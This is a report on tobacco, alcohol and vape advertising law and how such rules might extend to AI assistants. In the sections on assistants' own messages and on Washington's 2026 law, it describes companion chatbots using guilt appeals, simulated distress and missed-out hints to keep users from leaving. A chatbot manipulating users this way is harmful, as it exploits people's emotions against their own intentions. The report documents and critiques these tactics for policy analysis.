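# Advertising Restrictions on Harmful Products and Whether They Could Extend to AI Assistants

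## What advertising restrictions are and how they could apply to AI assistants

An advertising restriction is a legal limit on how a seller may promote a product that people can still buy. Governments have placed such limits on tobacco, alcohol, gambling and prescription drugs. Some rules ban advertising for a product in a whole medium, while others control who sees an advertisement, what it offers or what it claims. American states have started to write related rules for conversational AI products. Utah did so for mental health chatbots in 2025, and Washington did so for companion chatbots in 2026. Whether the older restrictions could extend to general assistants such as ChatGPT depends first on what counts as advertising.

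### Advertising, promotion and sponsorship

An advertisement is ordinarily a message that a seller pays to show the public. Promotion is broader and includes samples, discounts, gifts and anything else meant to raise sales. Sponsorship is support for an event, team or person in exchange for association with a brand. Restrictions often cover all three, because a company barred from one can move its money to another.

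The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO, 2003), defines advertising very broadly. It treats advertising and promotion as one category, which covers any commercial message, recommendation or "action" that promotes tobacco products or their use, is likely to do so or is meant to, even if only indirectly. It defines sponsorship as any contribution to an event, activity or individual with the same aim or effect. The treaty had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American advocacy group. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

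Under this wording, a regulator does not have to prove what a company intended, because a likely effect is enough. The word "action" covers conduct that carries no message, such as handing out free packs. A communication that names no brand can also qualify, because the definition covers promoting tobacco use as well as promoting a product. If a legislature borrowed the definition and replaced tobacco with AI assistants, a chatbot message urging the user to keep chatting would probably qualify, even though nobody had bought an advertising slot.

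American law offers a much narrower model. Section 1335 of the U.S. Code, *Unlawful advertisements on medium of electronic communication*, bans advertising cigarettes and little cigars on electronic media under the jurisdiction of the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, but does not cover billboards or free samples.

### Why restrict the marketing of a product that stays legal

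A state can limit the marketing of a product it considers harmful instead of banning its sale. Tobacco, for example, has many dependent users, and banning it would encourage smuggling, which parties to the WHO treaty already consider a serious problem even though cigarettes are legal. Under a marketing limit, adults can still buy the product, but the seller loses some of its means of persuading people to start or to use more. This compromise makes sense only if advertising raises total use. Parties to the treaty accepted that a comprehensive advertising ban would reduce consumption, but tobacco companies have long argued that advertising mainly moves existing smokers between brands.

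Deception is the least disputed reason for restricting advertising, because a misled buyer has not really made a choice. It also justifies the fewest restrictions, since many advertisements for harmful products, such as a cigarette advertisement showing friends beside a lake, make no false claim.

The argument for protecting children from advertising starts from their difficulty in discounting what sellers tell them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took this view in a 1964 toy case. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) recounts that the agency agreed with a hearing examiner that false claims aimed at children exploit buyers "unqualified by age or experience" to suspect exaggeration. Tobacco and alcohol advertisements that appeal to children also promote illegal sales, since children may not lawfully buy these products. General AI assistants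 have no comparable age limit in most places, so that part of the argument does not carry over to them. Adults watch and read many of the same things as children, so a limit strict enough to shield children also keeps information from adults.

Addiction weakens the argument that consumers choose freely. The preamble to the WHO treaty describes cigarettes as "highly engineered so as to create and maintain dependence". If that is right, an advertisement that prompts a first purchase also affects many later ones, and the usual reply that dissatisfied customers can stop buying is much less convincing. The Brookings commentary *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) extends this reasoning to AI companions. It describes flattery, declarations of love and constant messaging as addictive design, and adolescents as the users most at risk of emotional dependence,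 but acknowledges that studies of the harms are only beginning to appear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) allows that companion apps may not work through the traditional mechanisms of addiction, but argues that emotional pressure can similarly make people stay longer than they meant to.

Smoking harms other people, which justifies restricting tobacco advertising even if adults may take risks with their own health. Tobacco smoke injures bystanders and unborn children, and smoking burdens families and health systems. This reason applies poorly to AI assistants because the harms in the Brookings commentary, from encouragement of suicide to the loss of real friendships, fall mainly on the user, and none resembles passive smoking.

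### The main tools

Regulators usually combine several tools for one product. For example, the U.S. Code chapter *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising* (2008) both bans broadcast advertising of cigarettes and requires warning labels. Regulators also use some tools in unexpected cases. In a 1980 statement on unfair practices, the FTC cited a 1973 agreement with the cigarette company Philip Morris over free-sample razor blades, which the company had distributed in a way that let small children get hold of them.

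| Tool | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed media | Where any advertisement for the product may appear | The ban on cigarette advertising on US radio and television since January 1971 |
| Audience limits | Who is likely to see it | US distillers' voluntary code, which allows advertising only where a set share of the audience is of legal drinking age |
| Inducement limits | Samples, bonuses, free trials and rewards | The 1973 FTC agreement on free razor blades |
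| Claim rules | What the seller may assert | The US ban on false advertisements for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics |
| Warnings | What the seller must add | Health warnings on US cigarette packs |
| Settlements | Whatever the company agrees to give up | The 1998 agreement in which large US cigarette makers promised 46 states to stop using cartoon characters |

The categories overlap. The razor-blade agreement was a settlement, and the distillers' code is self-imposed and not backed by statute. The tools also require very different work from regulators. An official enforcing a ban on advertising in a medium only has to notice that an advertisement ran, while one enforcing a claim rule has to work out what the advertisement meant to the people who saw it and whether that was true.

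### Deceptive and unfair practices in US law

Much U.S. regulation of marketing rests on one sentence in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2018). The ban is not limited to particular products, so it already covers companies that sell AI assistants. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

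Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The agency can find an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, even without evidence that it fooled anyone. The agency considers the advertisement's overall impression, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. A seller can also deceive by leaving out information that a buyer needs to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

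The reasonable consumer standard protects sellers from unusual interpretations of their ads. Selling American-made "Danish pastry" is not legally deceptive, even if a few customers believe it came from Denmark. But when a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret the message. The agency also allows puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. However, it rejected a puffery defence from a company that had sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other inflated claims more believable.

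Materiality is often easy to show because the agency presumes it for express claims, and treats claims or omissions as material when they significantly involve health or safety.

A practice can be unfair without involving any falsehood. Under the U.S. Code, it is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC explained these conditions in its 1980 statement. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety, and a small harm to many people can qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, although the agency allowed for an exception in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. The FTC expects consumers to avoid injury through their own choices unless the seller has hindered those choices, for instance by withholding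 key information, by coercion, or by undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. Its example of undue influence was promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

The test originated in tobacco policy. The FTC first listed its criteria for unfairness in 1964, in a statement accompanying a rule on cigarette advertising and labelling. Those criteria included whether a practice offended public policy and whether it was immoral or unscrupulous. During the 1970s the agency used its unfairness power against practices it considered contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC's 1980 statement shifted the emphasis to consumer injury. In 1994 Congress wrote the injury test into the statute and added that public policy may serve as evidence but not as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. According to an FTC speech, the agency almost entirely avoided the unfairness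 power in the 1990s but later resumed using it. Under the injury test, a widespread feeling that AI companions are bad for society would not be enough for a case. The FTC would have to show an injury and weigh it against what users gain.

### AI assistants, companion chatbots and their revenue

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose conversational product that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.ai, simulates a continuing personal relationship. De Freitas and colleagues separate the two by how companies market them, since companion apps openly offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

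The legal line is less clear. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service and productivity bots unless they sustain such a relationship and produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A general assistant that remembers its users might well meet the definition. The Brookings commentary counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI among the products with companion features.

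Assistants earn money from subscriptions, fees from businesses that build on the underlying models, shopping and, more recently, advertising. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $20 billion in 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that its advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. Companion apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertisements, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three reward longer engagement. Advertising and in-app purchases do so directly. A flat monthly fee does so less directly, because the company pays for the computing power each extra message uses and gains only if attached users are slower to cancel.

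### Three possible targets of a rule

A law on "AI advertising" could restrict advertising for an assistant, advertising inside it, or the assistant's own messages that promote use or purchase.

Advertising *for* an assistant is the familiar case, in which a company describes its product to the public. Every tool in the table could apply in principle. De Freitas and colleagues recorded Replika's slogan in the Google Play app store as "The AI companion who cares". The FTC might regard that as puffery. If the company had aimed the slogan at lonely people, the FTC might also ask how a reasonable lonely person would understand it. Another app in their study, Flourish, called itself a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", which comes closer to a health claim.

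Advertising *inside* an assistant promotes other companies' products, beside or within the answers. The assistant is the medium, as television once was for cigarette advertising. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced labelled advertisements of this kind, for adults only. One worry is that an advertisement could pass for an ordinary answer and mislead reasonable users about something that affects their choices. This is the deception test that the FTC (2016) restated in its policy on advertisements that look like other content. Another worry is that what users tell an assistant could be used to target advertisements. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) pointed out that people tell chatbots about a divorce or depression in more detail than they would type into a search engine.

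Utah's law on mental health chatbots addresses both worries. Under the Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2026), a supplier that advertises a product in the conversation must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The Utah Code (2025) also forbids the supplier from using what a person has typed to choose which product to advertise or to tailor how the advertisement appears, but allows it to use that input to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. For example, if a user said they were lonely, the company could not use that to select an advertisement for a dating service, but it could use it to decide to advertise its own chatbot.

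The assistant's own messages are the hardest target to fit into older law, because the product and the promotion are the same thing. De Freitas and colleagues studied six widely used companion apps through 1,200 short conversations, each ending with a goodbye. In 37% of cases the app responded with one of six manipulative tactics, such as appealing to guilt or hinting that the user was about to miss something. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, so this audit measured only what the apps send. To measure how people react, the team ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made participants more likely to want to leave the app, which suggests that they may be bad for business in the long run.

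An unfairness case against such messages would have a fairly good precedent. In its 1980 statement, the FTC cited a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. But a person can close an app at any moment, and losing a few minutes and feeling a little guilty is not obviously a substantial injury. The case would look stronger if the message led to spending or if the user were a child.

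Washington's legislature avoided this difficulty by naming the tactics in a statute. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. An operator that knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against a list of "manipulative engagement techniques". The list in the Washington State Legislature's text includes simulated distress or guilt when the user wants to leave, and requests for gifts or in-app purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to maintain the relationship. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, so the state doesn't have to argue in each case that the tactic is unfair or deceptive. The request for money is advertising under any definition. American legislatures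 have more freedom to restrict commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction, but it is much less clear that a court would put the guilt appeal in that category, because it seeks only the user's time.

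## Tobacco: closing advertising media one after another

Tobacco law mostly grew by restricting one advertising medium after another, whereas Washington's legislature listed the practices it wanted chatbot operators to stop. Television and radio came first, followed later by billboards and sponsored events, and in some countries the cigarette pack. After each restriction, companies promoted cigarettes in the ways that were still allowed.

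### From the Surgeon General's report to free airtime

On 11 January 1964, US Surgeon General Luther Terry released an advisory committee's report that drew on more than 7,000 articles about smoking and disease. The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and probably in women, according to *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* by the CDC, the US public health agency. The FTC then proposed requiring health warnings on packs and in every cigarette advertisement.

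Congress accepted half of this in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which put a warning on packs but barred regulators from requiring health statements in advertisements until July 1969. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argued that the companies won in the long run. The act blocked state and local controls on cigarette advertising, and the warning gave manufacturers a defence when sick smokers sued.

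In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a private citizen, asked the television station WCBS for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He relied on the fairness doctrine, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) policy that required licensed stations to present both sides of controversial public issues. Although the commercials made no argument about health, Banzhaf said they took a side by showing youthful or sophisticated people enjoying cigarettes, which presented smoking as "a necessary part of a rich full life". WCBS replied that its news programmes had already covered the health question, and doubted that the doctrine applied to messages that only sold a product.

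The FCC sided with Banzhaf in June 1967. It refused to require equal time, but told stations that ran cigarette commercials to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. It stressed that the ruling applied only to cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling in *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968).

Stations usually ran about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) values the airtime donated between 1967 and 1971 at nearly $200 million. The three main networks broadcast 1,300 of these messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970, according to Lewit, Coate and Grossman's *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (1981).

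### Why the companies accepted a broadcast ban

By 1969 the cigarette companies faced pressure from two agencies. The bar on requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements was about to expire, and the FTC had indicated that it might require them. The FCC had proposed a rule to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, then told a Senate subcommittee that the industry was willing to end its broadcast advertising. The companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree to withdraw together.

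Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also sat on the Banzhaf case, explained the offer in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In Wright's account, commercials greatly strengthened brand loyalty but had little effect on whether people smoked, so a company that stopped advertising alone would lose customers to its rivals. But the commercials also triggered free anti-smoking messages, which persuaded people to quit. The companies would therefore all gain if they stopped advertising together.

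A legal ban solved this problem. Wright estimated that ending broadcast advertising would save the companies about $250 million in advertising costs and remove most of the anti-smoking messages from the air. The legislation also delayed FTC action on warnings and prohibited stricter state rules. The political scientist Gideon Doron described the ban as fully compatible with the industry's interests. But the companies might not have chosen it without the threat of compulsory warnings or an FCC ban.

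President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act in April 1970, and its ban on broadcast cigarette advertising began on 2 January 1971. Congress had delayed the ban by one day so that broadcasters could sell cigarette advertising during the New Year's Day football games, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

Six companies that ran radio stations challenged the ban in the Capital Broadcasting case. They argued that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that banning cigarette advertisements on the air but not in print was arbitrary under the Fifth Amendment. Two of the three judges disagreed, reasoning that the stations could still broadcast their own views on smoking and had lost only the revenue from carrying other companies' messages. They also found that Congress had a rational basis for singling out broadcasting, because a small child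 can follow a jingle but not a newspaper advertisement, and because stations use airwaves that belong to the public.

Wright objected that the government had treated cigarette commercials as statements on a public controversy when it ordered stations to air replies, but as ordinary product advertising when it banned them. He would have let Congress require warnings, remove deceptive claims and provide time for replies, but not end the debate by banning the commercials.

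The Supreme Court affirmed the majority's decision in 1972 without writing an opinion. The decision is a weak precedent for AI assistants because the judges ruled before the Supreme Court gave advertising substantial constitutional protection, and because the argument about public airwaves would not cover an advertisement on a website or in an app.

### What happened to the counter-advertising

Anti-smoking messages remained legal after the ban, and in 1971 the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit confirmed that stations could run them without giving the industry airtime to reply. But with no cigarette commercials to answer, stations no longer had to donate time for the messages, which now had to compete with every other public service announcement. According to the National Cancer Institute, there was no systematic national campaign against smoking until 2000, when a foundation created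 under the 1998 tobacco settlement launched one.

Wright blamed the ban for reversing a decline in smoking. According to government estimates reproduced in the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 528.9 billion in 1969, 536.4 billion in 1970 and 555.1 billion in 1971. However, Wright's dissent dated the end of the commercials to January 1970, a year too early. Consumption was already rising in 1970, when the networks aired more of the free messages than in 1968, so the ban cannot have started the rise, though it may have helped prolong it. Lewit and colleagues found that four earlier studies disagreed even about what caused the decline before 1970. Three credited the free messages, and the fourth credited a delayed reaction to the Surgeon General's report.

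### Where the money went

The largest cigarette manufacturers spent $361 million on marketing in 1970, including $220 million on television and radio. The National Cancer Institute reports that cigarette advertising fell by 20 to 30% in the first year of the broadcast ban. By 1975, total spending was back to roughly its 1970 level, adjusted for inflation, and most of it went to newspapers, magazines and billboards.

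| Year | Total marketing spending | Television and radio | Newspapers, magazines and outdoor | Trade payments, discounts, coupons and bonus offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $361 million | 61% | 20% | 9% |
| 1975 | $491 million | 0% | 65% | 15% |
| 1985 | $2.48 billion | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| 1995 | $4.90 billion | 0% | 11% | 66% |
| 2003 | $15.15 billion | 0% | 1% | 93% |
| 2022 | $8.01 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 97% |

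These shares are based on the FTC's spending categories, in each year's dollars. The agency did not collect separate figures for coupons and bonus offers until 1988, so the last column is probably too low for earlier years. The 2022 figure for print and outdoor advertising leaves out newspapers because only one company advertised in them, and the FTC does not publish figures that would reveal a single company's spending.

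Sponsorship also grew, with spending on public entertainment rising from $0.5 million in 1970 to $58 million in 1985. Stadium advertising was especially useful to the companies because cameras covering a match also showed the cigarette logos, which put the brands back on television without a commercial. Sports-related spending reached $128 million in 2000. The manufacturers have reported no sponsorship spending since 2010.

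By then the main form of promotion was the price discount, in which a manufacturer pays a shop or wholesaler to lower the price smokers pay. These payments came to $6.88 billion in 2022, the latest year in the FTC's series, while magazines received $4.9 million. Companies also cut prices to compete with cheap brands and to soften tax increases, so not all of this money was diverted from advertising. But marketing spending did not shrink in line with smoking. The FTC's totals work out at about 57 cents per pack in 2010 and 92 cents in 2022. The National Committee Against Smoking's *United States* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 77 to 93 cents, apparently because the study it summarises adjusted for inflation.

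The nearest equivalents for an AI assistant are a free tier and a discounted subscription. A law that only banned advertising in particular media would not affect either.

### The 2009 Tobacco Control Act

In 2009 the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products, including their advertising and promotion. The act also required the agency to revive its 1996 marketing rules. A federal court had blocked those rules in 1997 because it found that the FDA had no power to restrict tobacco advertising.

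Since mid-2010, FDA regulations have banned free samples of cigarettes, tobacco brand sponsorship of sporting, musical and other cultural events, and tobacco brand names on goods such as caps and T-shirts. The act itself banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but not menthol, which accounted for 36% of the major manufacturers' market in 2022. It also returned to states and cities the power to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content.

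Two of the strictest 1996 rules banned outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and public playgrounds and limited most remaining advertisements to black text on a white background, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Advertising*. The FDA dropped the outdoor ban after the Supreme Court struck down a similar Massachusetts limit in *Lorillard v. Reilly*. A federal appeals court rejected the black-and-white rule in 2012.

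Glantz and colleagues criticised the act, which Philip Morris had supported, as another compromise with the industry. They argued that even an ideal law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and the company led it. Advertising limits can plausibly have this effect for any product, since a new brand still has to make itself known. A limit on advertising for AI assistants might similarly protect ChatGPT from smaller competitors.

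The act did not ban price discounts, but some cities have tried to. Providence, Rhode Island, prohibited shops from redeeming tobacco coupons or offering multi-pack discounts. A federal appeals court upheld the ordinance in 2013, ruling that it regulated prices, not speech. This suggests that American governments may find it easier to restrict an inducement than to restrict advertising for it.

### Article 13 and the European directives

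The governments that negotiated the WHO tobacco treaty wanted to prevent companies from shifting their advertising from one medium to another. Article 13 requires each party to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining. The ban must include advertising that starts in one country and reaches another, as far as the party's law and technology allow.

A country whose constitution rules out a comprehensive ban is exempt from imposing one, but it must still restrict tobacco promotion. At a minimum, it must prohibit misleading promotion, require health warnings in advertisements and restrict incentives to buy. It must also limit advertising on radio, television and the internet and in print, and make companies disclose their marketing spending to the authorities. Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 treat shop displays and pack design as forms of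 advertising.

The European Union tried to ban tobacco advertising in nearly all media at once, but the ban failed because it exceeded the EU's legal powers. The EU had already banned tobacco advertising on television in 1989. In 1998 it adopted Directive 98/43/EC, which banned almost all other tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the member states. Germany, which had voted against the directive, asked the European Court of Justice to annul it.

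The EU's founding treaty expressly barred it from harmonising national laws solely to protect public health. It had therefore relied on its power to improve the internal market, arguing that different national advertising rules obstructed trade. In October 2000 the court accepted this argument for newspapers and magazines, which cross borders, but not for posters, cinema advertisements, or ashtrays and parasols in cafés, because banning those did not help cross-border trade. The directive also did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely, since member states could still impose stricter rules. The court annulled the whole directive because striking out only the invalid parts would have meant rewriting it.

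Directive 2003/33/EC covered only media and events with a cross-border element. It banned tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and online, along with sponsorship of radio programmes and international events. It left posters, cinemas and purely domestic events to national governments and guaranteed free movement for publications that complied.

Germany sued again, arguing that most newspapers hardly circulate abroad. In December 2006 the court upheld the new directive. It found that differences between national laws already hindered trade in publications, and that a ban limited to newspapers with foreign readers would have uncertain boundaries. It also held that the EU could give public health great weight in designing a measure, as long as the measure genuinely served the internal market. An AI assistant is available across Europe from launch, so an EU rule on advertising inside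 assistants would probably meet the cross-border condition more easily than the 1998 directive.

### Plain packaging

Australia had banned tobacco advertising in most conventional media by the time its parliament passed the Tobacco Plain Packaging Act in 2011, but the pack still advertised the brand whenever a smoker took it out. From 1 December 2012, all packs on sale had to be the same drab dark brown, without logos. Manufacturers could print the brand name only in a standard typeface, size and position, alongside large graphic warnings.

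Tobacco companies argued that Australia's plain packaging law took their trademarks without compensation. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim by six votes to one in 2012. The majority held that the government had severely restricted how the companies could use their property but had not acquired any property itself. Philip Morris Asia's investment treaty claim failed in 2015 because the company had restructured to gain treaty protection when it could already foresee the dispute. In 2020, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body upheld the rejection of complaints from Honduras and the Dominican Republic.

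Plain packaging is the tobacco rule most similar to regulating an assistant's own messages, because it restricts promotion that reaches someone who has already bought the product. The comparison is limited because removing a pack's logo doesn't change the cigarettes, whereas removing expressions of affection from a companion chatbot would change what the customer is paying for.

### Vapes and nicotine pouches at the end of 2026

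Newer nicotine products often fall outside the definitions in tobacco laws. The US broadcast ban now extends to smokeless tobacco, but not to e-cigarettes or nicotine pouches. The FTC notes that e-cigarettes are not cigarettes under the statutory definition, and nicotine pouches contain no tobacco leaf. Both can therefore be advertised on television, although the FDA may attach marketing conditions when it authorises a particular product.

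The largest US e-cigarette makers spent $859.4 million on marketing in 2021, according to the CDC. Official figures on marketing spending for nicotine pouches are harder to find, because the FTC announced only in 2024 that it planned to start collecting them. Truth Initiative (2026), an American anti-smoking group, found that pouch sales nearly tripled between January 2023 and December 2024.

The United Kingdom's much broader Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026, but its main advertising provisions have not yet taken effect. According to the ASA, the British advertising regulator, one section took effect immediately and widened the definition of a tobacco product in the country's 2002 advertising ban to include tobacco "consumed in any other way", which brings heated tobacco within the ban. The act also makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009,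 so Britain is gradually abandoning the compromise of letting every adult buy tobacco while restricting its marketing.

The government intends the ban on advertising and sponsorship of vapes and nicotine pouches to begin on 1 June 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Ending the advertising and sponsorship of vaping and nicotine products* (2026) describes the rules until then. Companies cannot advertise nicotine vapes on television or radio, in newspapers or magazines, or in most places online, but they can use billboards, shop windows and buses. Pouches face no specific advertising restrictions. To justify a comprehensive ban, the department cited the limited effect of partial bans on tobacco advertising and a rise in the share of children aged 11 to 17 who had noticed vape promotion in shops, from 37% in 2022 to 55% in 2025.

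The European Union is further behind. It restricts vape advertising in much the same media as Britain does now, but has no common rule on advertising nicotine pouches. In May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on modernising its tobacco advertising and product rules, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

The British ban will apply to anyone who publishes, designs, prints or distributes a promotional message in the course of business, and to anyone who provides the internet service that carries it. It would presumably cover an AI assistant that showed British users a paid vape advertisement. Businesses may still give factual information about their products, and pharmacists and doctors may promote unbranded vapes to smokers under an arrangement with a public health authority. It is less clear how the law would treat an assistant that recommended a particular vape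 without payment when a smoker asked for help quitting.

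## Alcohol: limiting the audience, the place and the message

Few governments restrict alcohol advertising as tightly as tobacco advertising. Most allow it but limit who is likely to see it, where it appears or what it says. Some rules are meant to keep advertisements away from children, and others ban images that make drinking attractive, whoever sees them. These compromises suit a product that many adults use without becoming dependent, and many adults probably use AI assistants that way too.

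### What France's Loi Évin permits

In France, the Barzach law of 1987 banned alcohol advertising on television, in youth magazines and at sports events, according to *La loi Évin relative au contrôle de la publicité* (Gallopel-Morvan, Spilka and colleagues, 2023). Companies could still use any medium the law did not name. Five professors of medicine campaigned for stricter rules, and Claude Évin, the health minister, asked them for a report. They recommended a complete ban on tobacco advertising and a partial ban on alcohol advertising. Opponents, including members of parliament from wine regions, replied that there was little evidence linking advertising to drinking. Parliament passed the Loi Évin in January 1991.

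The new law reversed the earlier approach by listing the permitted media and banning all the others. The current list appears in French Business Law's *Article L3323-2 of the French Public Health Code*. Companies may advertise alcohol on posters, in newspapers and magazines for adults, and on the radio at certain hours. They may also send catalogues, label their delivery vehicles and promote drinks at tastings and traditional fairs. Television and cinema are not on the list, so companies cannot use them. The law also bans sponsorship whose purpose or effect is to promote alcohol.

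Restricting the hours of alcohol advertising on radio can also limit who hears it. Mutatayi, Beccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Réglementation du marketing audiovisuel et numérique de l'alcool dans six pays européens*, report that French stations may carry alcohol advertising from midnight to 5 p.m. on most days. On Wednesdays, when many French children have traditionally been out of school, stations must stop at 7 a.m.

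French legislators originally wanted to ban alcohol advertising in media that push it at everyone and allow it in media that people choose to read, according to *La loi Evin sur les boissons alcooliques* (Basset, Lecas and Rigaud, 2015), a guide from the campaign group Addictions France. Advertising inside an AI assistant is hard to classify this way, because the user asked for the answer but not the advertisement.

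The law also restricts the content of permitted advertisements. They may include facts such as the drink's strength, origin, ingredients and method of production, and details of how to buy or serve it. They must not show people drinking or associate alcohol with pleasure, glamour, success or sport, and they must carry a warning that alcohol abuse is dangerous to health. A winemaker can put a bottle and the vineyard's name on a poster, but not a picture of friends sharing the bottle at a party.

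This goes well beyond the American rule against deception. A similar rule for companion chatbots would let a company advertise a chatbot's price and features but would probably forbid Replika's slogan about a companion who cares.

French courts have applied the law to magazine and newspaper articles as well as conventional advertisements. In 2013 a Paris court penalised an item in the celebrity pages of *Paris Match* that showed the actress Scarlett Johansson holding a bottle of champagne. The pictures came from the brand's advertising campaign abroad. In a 2007 case against the newspaper *Le Parisien*, the court found that articles about champagne were meant to increase sales by influencing readers psychologically. Basset and colleagues say that only a few of the group's roughly 70 lawsuits concerned press articles, but wine producers cited them as evidence that the law threatened journalism.

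### How later amendments loosened the law

The original law confined posters mainly to the areas where companies produced or sold alcohol. Since 1994 companies have been able to put them up anywhere.

In January 2008 a Paris court confirmed that online alcohol advertising was illegal because the internet was not on the list of permitted media, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The list dated from 1991, when the internet hardly existed, but the ban applied automatically to any medium not listed. Parliament added the internet in 2009, except for sites aimed mainly at young people and those run by sports organisations. Online advertisements must not obstruct what the user is reading or fill the screen between two pages. A factual wine advertisement below an assistant's answer might well meet these conditions.

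A further amendment, in the 2016 health reform, exempted material about the regions and traditions behind certain drinks. Gallopel-Morvan and colleagues took this to mean that producers of those drinks could now advertise on television and in cinemas. The text in French Business Law's *Article L3323-3-1 of the French Public Health Code* looks narrower, because it exempts references to a region, its know-how or its heritage rather than advertisements for the drink itself. Even the wine trade body Vin et Société tells its members that alcohol advertising on television is still illegal, although a programme may discuss food and wine pairings.

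The industry continued to advertise under the law. Basset and colleagues report that alcohol companies spent €237 million on advertising in 2003 and €459 million in 2011. Young people still saw a lot of it. In 2015, Gallopel-Morvan and colleagues surveyed 6,642 French pupils with an average age of 17.3. At least once a month, 73% saw alcohol advertising or promotions in supermarkets, 59% saw advertisements in newspapers or magazines, and 54% saw alcohol marketing online. When asked about the last advertisement they had seen, 13% said it made them want a drink.

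Gallopel-Morvan and colleagues concluded that the law did not protect young people effectively. But the survey included these questions for the first time, so it cannot show how much more advertising the pupils would have seen without the law. It also left out television and cinema commercials, which the law had removed.

### Stricter laws in Norway, Lithuania and Ireland

Norway has banned almost all alcohol advertising since 1975. EUCAM's *Lessons from European countries with successful policies to restrict alcohol advertising* (2025), a summary of talks on four national policies, calls Norway's "perhaps the most inspiring". The ban covers drinks above 2.5% alcohol and any other product with the same branding, so a brewer cannot promote its beer by advertising an alcohol-free version. Producers may still publish factual information on their own websites and advertise to the trade, and foreign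 magazines sold in Norway may carry alcohol advertisements.

Lithuania had some of the highest alcohol consumption in the world when its parliament voted for a near-total advertising ban in 2017. The ban began in 2018, along with higher taxes, shorter sales hours and a legal drinking age of 20. It covers print, billboards, broadcasting, cinema and the internet, including posts by ordinary users. It also prohibits free samples, coupons, competitions and gifts, which American cigarette companies had used when they lost other ways to advertise. Companies may still publish plain facts such as a drink's name, strength and price on their websites, and display products in shops. Since June 2024 they have also been allowed to mention awards, production traditions and food that goes well with a drink.

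Lithuania enforces its ban unusually quickly. Its drug, tobacco and alcohol agency can ask a court to remove or block an online advertisement aimed at Lithuanians, even if the website is abroad, and the court must consider the request within three days. But the ban does not cover alcohol-free beer and wine, which often look much like the alcoholic versions. Mutatayi and colleagues consider Lithuania's law the most protective of the six they compared, but they call such indirect promotion a growing threat.

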